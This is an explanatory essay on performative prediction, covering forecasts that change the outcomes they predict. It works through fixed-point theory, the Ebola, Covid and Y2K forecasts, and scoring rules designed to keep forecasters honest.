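In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could never produce a reliable economic forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains that he thought any forecast with enough authority would change the activity it was about. He believed this problem affected predictions about society in general, but not predictions about nature.

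Suppose forecasters announce a wheat shortage, and farmers prevent it by planting more wheat. The forecasters could allow for this and announce a smaller shortage, but farmers would react to that forecast too. Morgenstern illustrated this regress with Sherlock Holmes, who is fleeing Professor Moriarty by train. If Moriarty will be waiting at Dover, Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work that out too, so perhaps Holmes should go to Dover after all, and the reasoning never ends.

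### The answers of 1954

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered Morgenstern, and Herbert Simon did so separately. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private forecast, which nobody else hears, from a public one, which can change behaviour. They asked whether a public forecast could still come true.

Let *f* be the published forecast and *R*(*f*) the outcome that follows it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A forecast is self-consistent if *R*(*f*) = *f*, so that it is still correct after people have reacted to it. Mathematicians call such an *f* a fixed point of *R*.

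At least one forecast *f* equals its outcome *R*(*f*) whenever *R* is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The difference *R*(*f*) − *f* can't be negative when *f* is 0, because the outcome can't be below 0, and it can't be positive when *f* is 1, because the outcome can't be above 1. A continuous quantity can't go from positive to negative without passing through zero, so the difference must be zero for some forecast, which then equals its outcome. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts of several quantities at once.

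Simon applied the argument to election polls. A published poll may attract voters to the leading candidate (the bandwagon effect) or to the one who is behind (the underdog effect). Either way, if the result changes smoothly with the published figure, there is some share of the vote that will come true if published. Votes come in whole numbers, so the result must jump, but in an electorate of a million each jump is only a millionth of the total.

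The proof shows that a correct public forecast exists, but not that anyone can find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know all of *R*, including how far people will believe the forecast. *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) maintained that most self-defeating forecasts have at least one correct version. But *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) had found that a statistically correct forecast may not exist even in a well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

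Palacio-Vera's own model divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same as others. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be busy are hermits, and depositors who join a bank run are trackers. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people will believe it. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecast completely, a public forecast can come true even when a correct private one is impossible, so the forecaster's main problem is being believed.

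In a pandemic, some people skip a vaccine because they expect others to take it, and some panic-buy because they expect everyone else to. A forecast that predicts both high vaccine uptake and empty shops could therefore reduce uptake and help to empty the shops.

### An outbreak that responds to its forecast

Suppose an outbreak has an 80 percent chance of becoming a disaster if nobody hears a forecast. A published forecast makes people more careful, and the higher it is, the more careful they become. If the forecast is *f*, the chance of disaster is

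*R*(*f*) = 0.8 − 0.6*f*

If a forecaster publishes the private estimate of 0.8, people take more care and the chance falls to 0.32, so the forecast is wrong. The self-consistent forecast *f* satisfies *f* = 0.8 − 0.6*f*, which gives *f* = 0.5. If the forecaster publishes 0.5, people take enough care to make the chance 0.5.

The forecaster can also find this number by trial and error, using each new chance of disaster as the next forecast:

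| Forecast published | Chance of disaster that follows |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 0.32 | 0.61 |
| 0.61 | 0.44 |
| 0.44 | 0.54 |
| 0.54 | 0.48 |

The forecasts alternate above and below 0.5 but get closer to it, because each one is 0.6 times as far away as the last. If people reacted twice as strongly near 0.5, each forecast would be 1.2 times as far away as the last. A self-consistent forecast would still exist, but reissuing the forecast would move it away from that value.

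The answer also depends on how much people believe the forecaster. If they react only half as strongly, the chance of disaster is 0.8 − 0.3*f*, and the self-consistent forecast is about 0.62. If the forecaster expected the full reaction and published 0.5, the actual chance would be 0.65.

### When no published number is correct

Governments often react to forecasts less gradually. Suppose a government does nothing if the forecast is 0.5 or lower, but takes emergency measures if it is higher, and the measures cut the chance of disaster from 0.8 to 0.1. No forecast can then be accurate, because a forecast of 0.5 or lower leaves the chance at 0.8 and a higher one reduces it to 0.1. If the forecast is repeatedly updated to match the resulting chance, it alternates between 0.8 and 0.1 indefinitely. The 1954 proof doesn't apply, because the chance of disaster changes abruptly when the forecast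 passes 0.5.

The same thing can happen in the running example. The government buys the preventive programme if the annual risk is above 4 in 10,000, the programme's break-even point. Suppose the risk without the programme is 6 in 10,000. If the modellers publish that figure, the government buys the programme, which halves the risk to 3 in 10,000. If they publish 3 in 10,000, the government doesn't buy it and the risk stays at 6. When the risk without the programme is between 4 and 8 in 10,000, any figure they publish will be wrong. Above 8, half the risk is still enough to justify the programme, so the modellers can publish the halved figure and be right.

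The original forecast of 1 in 10,000 is outside this range, but allowing for a flawed model can move it inside. With a 10 percent chance that the model is unsound, and an annual risk of 1 in 300 in that case, the corrected forecast is 4.2 in 10,000. The modellers can avoid the problem by making a conditional forecast, which gives the risk both with and without the programme.

### A correct forecast can be a bad one

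A self-consistent forecast is accurate, but the outcome it predicts may be terrible. If the chance that an outbreak becomes a disaster is 0.8 − 0.6*f*, where *f* is the published forecast, the correct forecast is 0.5 and half of all outbreaks become disasters. If the forecaster exaggerated and published 1, only a fifth would.

Exaggeration might save lives the first time, but people would eventually notice that disasters followed only a fifth of the warnings that called them certain. If they then reacted half as strongly, the same warning would leave the chance of disaster at 0.5, and honest forecasts would also lose some of their effect. A forecaster who expects to issue many warnings therefore has a practical reason to be accurate, as well as an ethical one.

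More than one forecast can also be self-consistent. A bank might have a 2 percent chance of failing if the published forecast is below 10 percent, because its depositors stay calm, and a 95 percent chance if the forecast is above 60 percent, because they rush to withdraw their money. Between those levels, the chance rises steadily. Forecasts of 2 percent and 95 percent are then both correct. So is a forecast of about 19 percent, but if it were slightly off, each update to match the resulting chance of failure would move it further away. A forecaster who considers only accuracy has no reason to choose 2 percent over 95 percent, although the difference matters greatly to the depositors.

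### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a more general theory, from machine learning, of predictions that change outcomes. It starts with a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. The bank charges more interest to borrowers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. Borrowers may also change their finances to get a better score. Once the bank uses the model, its future data therefore differ from the data the model was built on.

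Let θ stand for the model's adjustable numbers and *D*(θ) for the data that appear once the model is in use. Perdomo and colleagues define two kinds of success:

- A model is **performatively stable** if no other model has a lower average error on the data that it produces. Retraining on those data would give the same model again.
- A model is **performatively optimal** if it has the lowest average error when every model is judged on the data that it would itself produce.

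Stability is the counterpart of a self-consistent forecast. It is easier to check than optimality, because the bank needs data only from the model it is using. To check optimality, the bank would have to know what would have happened under every other model.

In a simple case adapted from the paper, a borrower's chance of default is 0.6 + 0.2*f*, where *f* is the bank's forecast. A forecast of 0.75 is stable, because 75 percent of such borrowers then default. But the optimal forecast, judged by average squared error, is about 0.83. This is too high, since only 77 percent then default, but its average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.183 instead of 0.188. The error falls because the higher forecast pushes more people into default, which makes their behaviour easier to predict. An optimal model in this sense may therefore be worse for everyone except the person scoring it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner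 call this way of reducing error steering, as opposed to learning.

Banks and other companies usually deal with changing data by retraining their models. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best setting, and β limits how quickly the slope of the error can change when the model or the data change. Retraining therefore works if people don't react too strongly, but it may never settle if they do or if the error lacks these properties.

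The outbreak example is a special case with squared error and a single number to predict, so γ and β are both 2 and ε has to be below 1. Its ε is 0.6, which is why each forecast was 0.6 times as far from 0.5 as the one before.

This theory fits bank lending better than catastrophe forecasting. It assumes that the same model always produces the same reaction, but people who remember false alarms may react differently to the next forecast. It also assumes that the forecaster can try again after each mistake, which is possible with loans but not with a pandemic worse than any on record. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, note that someone who knows the reactions well enough can simulate them and retrain the model in simulation. For a pandemic, modellers would have to add a model of how governments and the public respond to forecasts,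 and validate it against very few past pandemics.

### Always possible, not always desirable

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) answered Morgenstern's question for cases where people's reactions change abruptly as the forecast changes. He proved that a forecaster can always find calibrated predictions, however people react to them. "Calibrated" here means that events given a 30 percent chance happen about 30 percent of the time, not that a model's parameters have been adjusted.

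The forecaster may have to choose between forecasts at random. If the government acts only on forecasts above 0.5, the forecaster could publish 0.5 for four outbreaks out of seven and slightly more than 0.5 for the other three. The government ignores the four, which have an 80 percent chance of disaster, and acts on the three, which then have a 10 percent chance. The average chance of disaster across all seven is 50 percent, which matches the forecasts. In the game theory solution to the problem of Holmes and Moriarty, Holmes similarly chooses his station at random.

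But these forecasts are correct only if we ignore the tiny difference between the two numbers. They also protect the public poorly. If the forecaster always published slightly more than 0.5, the government would always act, and only a tenth of outbreaks would become disasters, instead of half. The usual score, average squared error, is about 0.25 under both policies, because a forecast of about 0.5 misses by about 0.5 whether or not the disaster happens.

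Perdomo shows that calibrated forecasts can be the least accurate ones available. In his example, the chance of an event is always one percentage point away from the forecast, in the direction of 50 percent. A forecaster who switches at random between 50 percent and very slightly more is calibrated, but the event is as unpredictable as a coin toss. If the forecaster always published 0 percent instead, the event would happen only 1 percent of the time, and the forecast would nearly always be right.

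The method also needs a lot of data. Its error shrinks with the square root of the number of outcomes observed, so halving the error takes four times as many outcomes. A school that predicts which students will drop out can collect enough, but a forecaster of global pandemics can't.

### Prevented or simply wrong

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the forecaster can say that the warning prevented it, and critics can say that the danger was never real. The outcome often doesn't show who is right. Suppose a reader thinks two views of an outbreak are equally likely. On the first, the chance of disaster is 80 percent without government action and 10 percent with it. On the second, the forecaster is an alarmist and the chance is 10 percent either way. If the government acts and no disaster follows, the reader learns nothing about which view is right, because that result had a 90 percent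 chance on both. If the government does nothing and no disaster follows, the odds become 4.5 to 1 in favour of the second view.

The most informative evidence therefore comes from places where people didn't act. Investigators can check the timing, since an action can't explain an improvement that began before it. They can also test the assumptions behind the forecast, such as how deadly the virus is. If the forecaster also predicted what would happen if people acted, investigators can compare that prediction with what happened.

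People also react to the disaster itself. If neighbours are dying of a disease, most people will become more careful without hearing any forecast. A forecast that leaves this reaction out has a structural model error, and the forecaster can't credit the warning for the resulting gap between forecast and outcome.

### Ebola in 2014

In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 reported Ebola cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after allowing for unreported ones, if nothing more was done and people didn't change their behaviour. By that date the two countries had reported about 19,000.

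The CDC wanted its projection to prompt a response that would keep it from coming true. Its director, Tom Frieden, said at the time that he expected the response to prevent the worst case. The agency also projected that the epidemic would be almost over by January if about 70 percent of patients were soon in treatment units or other settings that limited spread. Liberia had only a handful of new cases a week by then, which fits the second projection much better than the first.

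But the timing suggests that the published forecast had little to do with the decline in Liberia. President Obama announced a military mission to help the country a week before the CDC published its figures, though officials may have seen them earlier. New cases in Liberia were already falling in October, and the first treatment units built by American troops didn't open until November. The New York Times later reported that the 11 units had treated only 28 Ebola patients in total. Liberians, who had seen the epidemic for themselves, had changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead.

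Other forecasts from late 2014 were also too high. *A Critique of Pandemic Catastrophe Modeling* compares several of them with the World Health Organization's counts:

| What researchers predicted | Weeks ahead | Prediction | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed and probable cases in Guinea | 6 | 5,740 | 1,820 |
| Confirmed and probable cases in Liberia | 6 | 9,890 | 4,240 |
| Confirmed and probable cases in Sierra Leone | 6 | 5,000 | 4,602 |
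| Total cases in Liberia | 10 | 9,400 to 47,000 | Under 7,000 |
| Reported cases in Liberia | 12 | 20,471 to 94,143 | 7,819 |
| New cases a day in Liberia | 15 | 249 to 545 | Under 50 |

The six-week forecasts are especially informative because six weeks is little time for a warning to lead to new aid, trained staff and fewer infections. The six-week forecast for Guinea was still about three times too high. Publishing the forecast probably doesn't explain most of that error, and it is more likely that the modellers overestimated how long the early growth would continue.

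The response did matter in Sierra Leone, where the epidemic peaked later. Adam Kucharski and colleagues estimated in 2015 that extra treatment beds had prevented about 57,000 cases there by early February. Their estimate also comes from a model, and it measures the effect of the beds rather than the effect of the forecast. Even if it is right, 57,000 cases is only a small part of the gap between the projected 1.4 million and the actual total.

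The epidemic could still have been much worse. In July 2014 a man infected with Ebola flew from Liberia to Lagos, a city of about 21 million people. Nigerian health workers contained the outbreak quickly. If the virus had spread through the city, the World Health Organization's projections of deaths would most likely have been far too low, according to *A Critique of Pandemic Catastrophe Modeling*.

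### Covid in March 2020

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published an estimate that Covid-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain if neither the government nor the public did anything to slow it, a scenario they called unlikely. They projected about 250,000 deaths with moderate measures, and far fewer if the government kept stricter ones in place most of the time until a vaccine arrived.

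The British government asked people to avoid unnecessary contact that day and ordered them to stay at home a week later. Ministers' advisers had already seen similar estimates, and people had seen the news from Italian hospitals, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to the report. By the end of June, Britain had recorded about 40,000 deaths.

The gap between 510,000 and 40,000, which critics have taken as proof that the model was wrong, probably arose because people reduced their contacts. The forecast could have been far too high if the virus was much less deadly than the researchers assumed, or if it would have stopped spreading by itself. They assumed that it would infect 81 percent of the population and kill about 0.9 percent of those infected. Antibody surveys in England later pointed to a similar death rate, but found that only about 6 percent of adults had been infected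 by the summer. The virus had therefore stopped spreading while most people could still catch it, and infections surged again in the winter, when more people died than in the spring.

It is harder to say whether the government's orders were responsible, because many people had started staying at home before them. The statistician Simon Wood argued that infections were probably already falling before the stay-at-home order. Another Imperial study estimated that government measures had saved about 3 million lives in 11 European countries by early May. But it compared events with a scenario in which nobody changed their behaviour, so its estimate included any lives saved by precautions that people would have taken anyway.

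Sweden provides a better test because it never ordered its population to stay at home, so a lockdown can't explain an error in the forecast. In April 2020 researchers there adapted Imperial's approach and predicted a median of 96,000 deaths under Sweden's actual policy. The country had recorded fewer than 6,000 by the end of July. Swedes reduced their contacts voluntarily, and the model apparently allowed for too little of this.

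Ferguson also forecast deaths for the path Britain took. He told a parliamentary committee on 25 March that, with the new restrictions, they were unlikely to exceed 20,000. That was about half the actual toll, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he was simply an alarmist.

The 510,000 figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of deaths in a country where nobody reacts to a deadly epidemic. In any real country some people would react, so subtracting the actual deaths from 510,000 doesn't show how many lives the report or the lockdown saved.

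### The year-2000 computer bug

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they couldn't tell 2000 from 1900. During the 1990s experts warned that such programs would fail at the turn of the century. Some expected mistakes in bills and payrolls, while others expected power cuts and a breakdown of the financial system. By common estimates, governments and companies spent $300 billion or more on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

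The Y2K warnings clearly led companies to search their programs for two-digit years and change them. Engineers could confirm that the fault was real by setting a computer's clock forward. Some systems also failed early without any test. In 1997, a Michigan grocery sued the supplier of its tills because the tills crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000.

How much damage the repairs prevented is less certain. Italy and Russia spent much less than the United States or Britain and had few serious problems, which suggests that the United States and Britain wasted much of their money. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because countries that started late could use software that its makers had already repaired for other customers, and Russia depended less on computers.

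But repairs made elsewhere couldn't fix programs that an organisation had written for itself. If the bug could have brought down a modern economy, some of those programs should have failed badly in the countries that did the least to prepare. The forecasts of general collapse were therefore probably wrong, even though many of the repairs were worthwhile.

Because of a missed repair, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women from January 2000. More than 150 of them received wrong estimates of the risk that their baby had Down's syndrome. The computer never crashed, and staff didn't find the fault until May.

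## State and score a forecast that people will act on

Modellers who expect people to react to their forecast can keep it private, seal it until after the event, publish one number that allows for the reaction, publish several scenarios, or give a separate probability of disaster for each action people might take. They also need a suitable scoring method, because the usual ones can reward a forecaster for making a disaster more likely.

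### What to publish

Withholding a forecast keeps it from changing the outcome, but also keeps people from using it to prepare. This makes sense mainly when announcing the forecast would cause the damage, as with a forecast that a healthy bank will suffer a run.

A forecaster can instead seal the forecast by leaving a dated copy with a third party or by publishing a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the text that would no longer match if anyone changed a word. After the event, anyone can open the forecast and score it by ordinary methods, because it had no effect on the outcome. The forecaster has to register every sealed forecast, or they could seal twenty and open only the best. But a sealed forecast can't warn anyone, which is hard to defend if people could have prevented the disaster. Sealing is better for details that nobody needs in order to act. For example, modellers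 could publish a warning about an outbreak and seal their predictions of weekly deaths in each region, though the predictions would have to allow for people's reaction to the warning.

A self-consistent forecast is useful immediately and is still correct after people react to it. But the forecaster has to know how people will react, and there may be no self-consistent forecast, or several.

Scenarios don't include probabilities, and *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice* (2025), a paper by American modellers and health officials, recommends distinguishing them from forecasts. Planners can use scenarios whatever people do. However, readers often mistake the most frightening scenario for a prediction, as many did with Imperial College's scenario of 510,000 Covid deaths, and modellers who publish enough scenarios can always point to one that came close. The government in the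 running example also needs probabilities to decide whether its $20 billion programme is worth buying.

### A probability for each action

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if people take a named action and the probability if they don't. If the probability of a catastrophe is 0.8 without emergency measures and 0.1 with them, and a government will take the measures only if the forecast is above 0.5, no single number can be correct. A forecast above 0.5 lowers the probability to 0.1, and any other forecast leaves it at 0.8. A conditional forecast that gives both probabilities is correct whatever the government decides, though it can still influence the decision.

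Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, call an outcome forecast-invariant if the forecast has no further effect on it once the action is fixed. They proved that modellers who know which factors influence which, but not how, can be sure a correct conditional forecast exists only if the outcome is forecast-invariant.

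This requires the forecast to affect the outcome only through the named action. If the public hears "0.8 without the measures" and stays at home, the chance of disaster without the measures might fall to 0.6. Modellers can include the public's behaviour among the conditions, but they would then have to give six probabilities for just two government policies and three levels of public caution.

The modellers must also avoid confusing the effect of an action with the circumstances in which people take it. Suppose emergency measures halve the chance of disaster, from 80 to 40 percent for a severe virus and from 20 to 10 percent for a mild one. If governments act only against the severe virus, disaster follows 40 percent of outbreaks with measures and 20 percent of those without. Anyone who used these frequencies as a conditional forecast would conclude that the measures double the chance of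 disaster.

Boeken and colleagues admit that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice. They mention that Covid forecasters in Germany and Poland instead predicted only a short time ahead, before new measures could have much effect. Such short-range forecasts don't help a government deciding whether to prevent a pandemic.

In the running example, the conditional forecast would be 1 in 10,000 a year without the programme and 1 in 20,000 with it. The modellers would have to specify what the programme includes and how soon it takes effect, because neither forecast would apply if a government bought half of it two years late.

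### AI forecasts with a condition attached

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, attaches a condition to its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They define its arrival as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI.

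The group's forecasts changed quickly during 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for an automated coder, an earlier milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened timelines only slightly. The larger change in November came after METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had in the past.

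The condition matters because a forecast like this could persuade governments or companies to slow down. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that collective action to limit progress would lengthen the timelines. If such action were taken and the superhuman researcher arrived in 2032, the forecast would not have failed, because its condition would not have been met.

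But the condition doesn't remove every effect of the forecast. A company that believes its rivals are a year from such a system may spend more and work faster, which would help the forecast come true even if no slowdown occurs. The word "substantial" also needs a definition agreed in advance, or a forecaster could blame a failed prediction on any brief pause.

To get the overall probability, readers also have to estimate the chance of a slowdown. If the chance of arrival in 2027 were 60 percent without a slowdown and zero with one, a 30 percent chance of a slowdown would make the overall chance 42 percent. Mowshowitz puts the chance for 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. His disagreement with the AI Futures Project may therefore be smaller than it looks, unless both estimates assume no slowdown.

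### How ordinary scoring goes wrong

A proper scoring rule scores probabilities so that a forecaster who can't affect the outcome does best by reporting honestly. The usual one, squared error, sets the penalty as the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 0.7 and 0.22 for saying 0.8.

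If the forecast is *f* and the true chance is *p*, the expected penalty is

(*p* − *f*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The term (*p* − *f*)² measures the error in the forecast, and *p*(1 − *p*) measures how unpredictable the event is. A weather forecast can't affect this unpredictability, but a performative forecast can reduce it, as the bank's did in the lending example.

Suppose forecasts of 0.3 and 0.95 are both self-consistent, so that the probability of disaster matches whichever one is published. The expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the lower forecast and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the higher one. A forecaster could honestly publish either, but would expect a better score from the one that makes disaster nearly certain.

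Dishonesty can score better still. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that publishes the chance of a run on a bank, which its readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. They give a formula for the readers' reaction:

*R*(*f*) = *f* − 1.5(*f* − 0.1)(*f* − 0.6)(*f* − 0.9)

The self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Their expected penalties, and those for forecasts of 0 and 1, are as follows:

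| Forecast published | Chance of a run that follows | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

Under squared error, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 for a bank run score equally well, though the bank probably survives the first forecast and probably doesn't survive the second. A forecaster who announces that a run is certain gets the lowest penalty.

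The same problem arises beyond squared error and banks. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, for any smooth rule of this kind and under fairly mild assumptions about people's reactions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it is at one of the extremes. For squared error, the best-scoring forecast differs from the resulting chance by at most half of *s*, where *s* is the largest change in the outcome per unit change in the forecast. If *s* is 0.2, the forecaster might score better by being wrong by up to 10 percentage points. In the researchers' simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percent were common.

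### Repairs for a single probability

For events that either happen or don't, Oesterheld and colleagues showed that a suitable scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to a self-consistent one, meaning a forecast that still matches the event's probability after people respond to it. Designing the rule requires knowing an upper limit on how strongly the outcome responds to the forecast.

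For example, suppose the forecaster receives (1 + 20*f*)*e*^(−20*f*) if there is no disaster and (20*f* − 19)*e*^(−20*f*) if there is one. This rule is proper, and the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most *s*/20, or 5 percentage points even if *s* is 1. The expected reward at a self-consistent forecast is *e*^(−20*f*), so the forecaster now prefers 0.3 to 0.95. But the reward at 0.95 is about 440,000 times smaller, so someone who correctly expects a disaster has almost no reason to be careful.

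This approach doesn't work if the government acts only when the forecast passes a threshold, because the outcome then jumps and *s* has no limit. Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that no rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero when there are more than two possible outcomes, as in a pandemic forecast that distinguishes mild, severe and catastrophic outbreaks.

Researchers have found that prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, can lead to forecasts that are self-consistent or close to it. A trader too small to move the price can't profit by changing the public's reaction, so they do best by betting on what will happen given the current price. But a market may still settle on a probability of 0.95 when 0.3 was possible.

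Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, proposes paying the forecaster a fixed fee and using audits to punish dishonesty. Suppose an event would have a 0.7 chance without a forecast, and any forecast moves that chance a quarter of the way towards the forecast value. A forecaster scored by squared error does best by reporting 0.8. Adding an expected audit penalty of twice the squared gap between the report and 0.7 lowers the best report to 0.72. If a fixed fee replaces the squared-error score and the audit remains, the forecaster gains nothing from influencing the event, so the best report is 0.7.

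An auditor has to recognise a dishonest forecast without knowing the true probability, and Chan notes that a false forecast may look just as plausible as an honest one. It is also unclear how to penalise an algorithm. Simulations make part of the auditor's job easier, because the auditor can rerun the code and check that it produces the published figure. That would catch a modeller who changed 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 before publication, but not one who chose the assumptions to get the desired answer.

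### Repairs for conditional forecasts

Conditional forecasts create a different temptation, which is to lie in order to steer the decision toward a more predictable outcome. Boeken and colleagues illustrate this with an example adapted from Othman and Sandholm. Applied to an outbreak, the example might have a government choose between border controls, which have a 50 percent chance of containing the virus, and a vaccination campaign, which has a 25 percent chance. The government picks the option with the higher forecast. An honest forecaster expects a squared error of 0.25, because the government chooses border controls, which are as likely to fail as to succeed. If the forecaster falsely says that border controls have only a 20 percent chance, the government chooses vaccination and the expected error falls to about 0.19. The lie goes undetected because the government never tries border controls.

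Boeken and colleagues proved that no ordinary scoring rule can prevent this kind of manipulation in general, even when the outcome is forecast-invariant. The fixes they discuss therefore use information beyond the forecast and a single outcome.

The government could pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out, plus a small bonus for accuracy. For example, it could pay 1 if the outbreak is contained and 0 if not, plus a bonus of 0.2 × (1 − squared error). The honest forecaster then expects to earn 0.65 and the dishonest one about 0.41. The government has to know that its options differ enough to keep the bonus from outweighing the main payment. Here their chances of success differ by 0.25, so a bonus of up to 0.2 is safe. The forecaster then has a reason to be accurate about the chosen option, but not about the exact chance of success under the rejected one.

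Another repair is to estimate how unpredictable the event was and subtract this from the penalty, so that only the error in the forecast counts. If *n* outbreaks follow the same forecast and action, and a fraction *q* become disasters, the corrected penalty is

(*q* − *f*)² − *q*(1 − *q*)/(*n* − 1)

On average this is zero for any correct forecast, so a forecaster no longer gains by choosing 0.95 over 0.3, or the reverse. The formula also needs at least two outcomes for each action, so it can't be used for a catastrophe that happens once.

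A decision market uses bets to compare actions. Traders bet on the outcome of each action, the decision-maker uses the prices to choose one, and the market cancels the bets on the others. Traders can therefore mislead the decision-maker in the same way as the forecaster who lied about border controls. Yiling Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that decision-makers can remove the incentive to lie by giving every action some chance of being chosen at random, and dividing the chosen action's score by its chance of being chosen. If the government had a 1 percent chance of choosing border controls and chooses them, it multiplies their score by 100. The forecaster's expected penalty for lying about border controls is then the same as if the government always chose them.

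The decision-maker must be willing to carry out the worse action if the random draw selects it. Lowering its chance to one in a million multiplies the payments by a million if it is selected.

Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) avoids randomising by making forecasters compete. Each receives their own score minus their rival's, so neither gains by making the event easier to predict, since that helps both equally. However, if both forecasters rely on the same faulty model and publish the same wrong number, neither is penalised.

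### The branch nobody sees

If the government in the running example buys the programme and a century passes without a pandemic, it learns almost nothing about the risk it would have faced without the programme. It could in principle compare the two risks by tossing a coin each year to decide whether to run the programme. But that would mean deliberately leaving people unprotected in some years, and at these probabilities a pandemic would occur only about once in 13,000 years.

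Governments can randomise smaller choices. If there isn't enough equipment to protect every region at once, they can choose by lottery which regions get it first, and researchers can compare the outbreaks that follow. This would test the assumed effect of the equipment, though in a large pandemic infections would spread between the regions and make the comparison less reliable.

Researchers can sometimes measure how a forecast affects the outcome. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, point out that this effect is hard to isolate because a forecast usually depends on the same circumstances as the outcome. If a model always gives high-risk regions a high forecast, researchers can't tell how those regions would have done with a low one. Adding some randomness to the forecasts can solve this. Issuing forecasts in steps can also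 solve it, because regions just above and just below the threshold for a red warning are nearly alike but receive different warnings. Both methods require a record of each forecast and its outcome. Few kinds of catastrophe forecast are issued in large enough numbers for this, but local outbreak warnings might be.

### How the Covid scenario hub was scored

The US Covid-19 Scenario Modeling Hub published projections for several possible futures and later had to judge them all against what actually happened. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) assesses the 14 rounds of projections the Hub released between February 2021 and November 2022. In each round, four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths three months to a year ahead.

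Nearly every round had four scenarios, which combined two possibilities for each of two factors. For example, vaccination might be high or low, and a new variant might be more or less contagious. Each team ran its own model for every scenario. The Hub then averaged the teams' probabilities, and from the fourth round on it left out the highest and lowest values.

A projection could miss because the scenario's assumptions didn't come true or because the model was wrong, so the evaluators checked the two causes separately. They had data on 19 of the 28 factors, and for 14 of them the real value mostly fell between the two assumed values. New variants caused the most trouble. In half the rounds, a variant that the scenarios had not anticipated became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection. Omicron made another round obsolete before the Hub could publish it.

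To test the models, the evaluators discarded the weeks after an unexpected variant took over. For the remaining weeks, they kept only the scenarios whose assumptions had turned out closest to reality. This left 31 percent of the original combinations of scenario and week, with these results:

| Measure | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the Hub's 95 percent range contained the real figure | 79% | 80% | 78% |
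| The same for a typical single model | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Hub's error relative to assuming no change from current levels | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Hub's error relative to forecasts made four weeks ahead | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

Combining the models helped a great deal, but the real figure still fell outside the Hub's range about four times as often as it should have. The Hub's projections were much better than assuming no change but worse than the four-week forecasts, as expected, since those usually used more recent data. In 43 percent of cases, the Hub correctly identified whether numbers were rising, flat or falling, compared with 33 percent for guessing. It identified only 24 percent of the increases, the periods when hospitals most need a warning.

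The method of selecting scenarios did not fully separate bad assumptions from bad models. If it had, the selected projections should have been the most accurate, but they ranked first in only 24 of 42 comparisons. Some projections were apparently accurate despite wrong assumptions. Selecting scenarios with hindsight also favoured the Hub over ordinary forecasters, who had to commit to one future. Howerton and colleagues suggest running the models again with the assumptions that came true, which would be a cleaner test.

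They did not test the differences between scenarios, although these matter most to a government choosing what to do. In September 2022, American officials recommended updated booster vaccines for a wide range of ages, partly because of the Hub's projections. A model could have predicted the following winter accurately and still have been wrong about how many people would have died without that recommendation.

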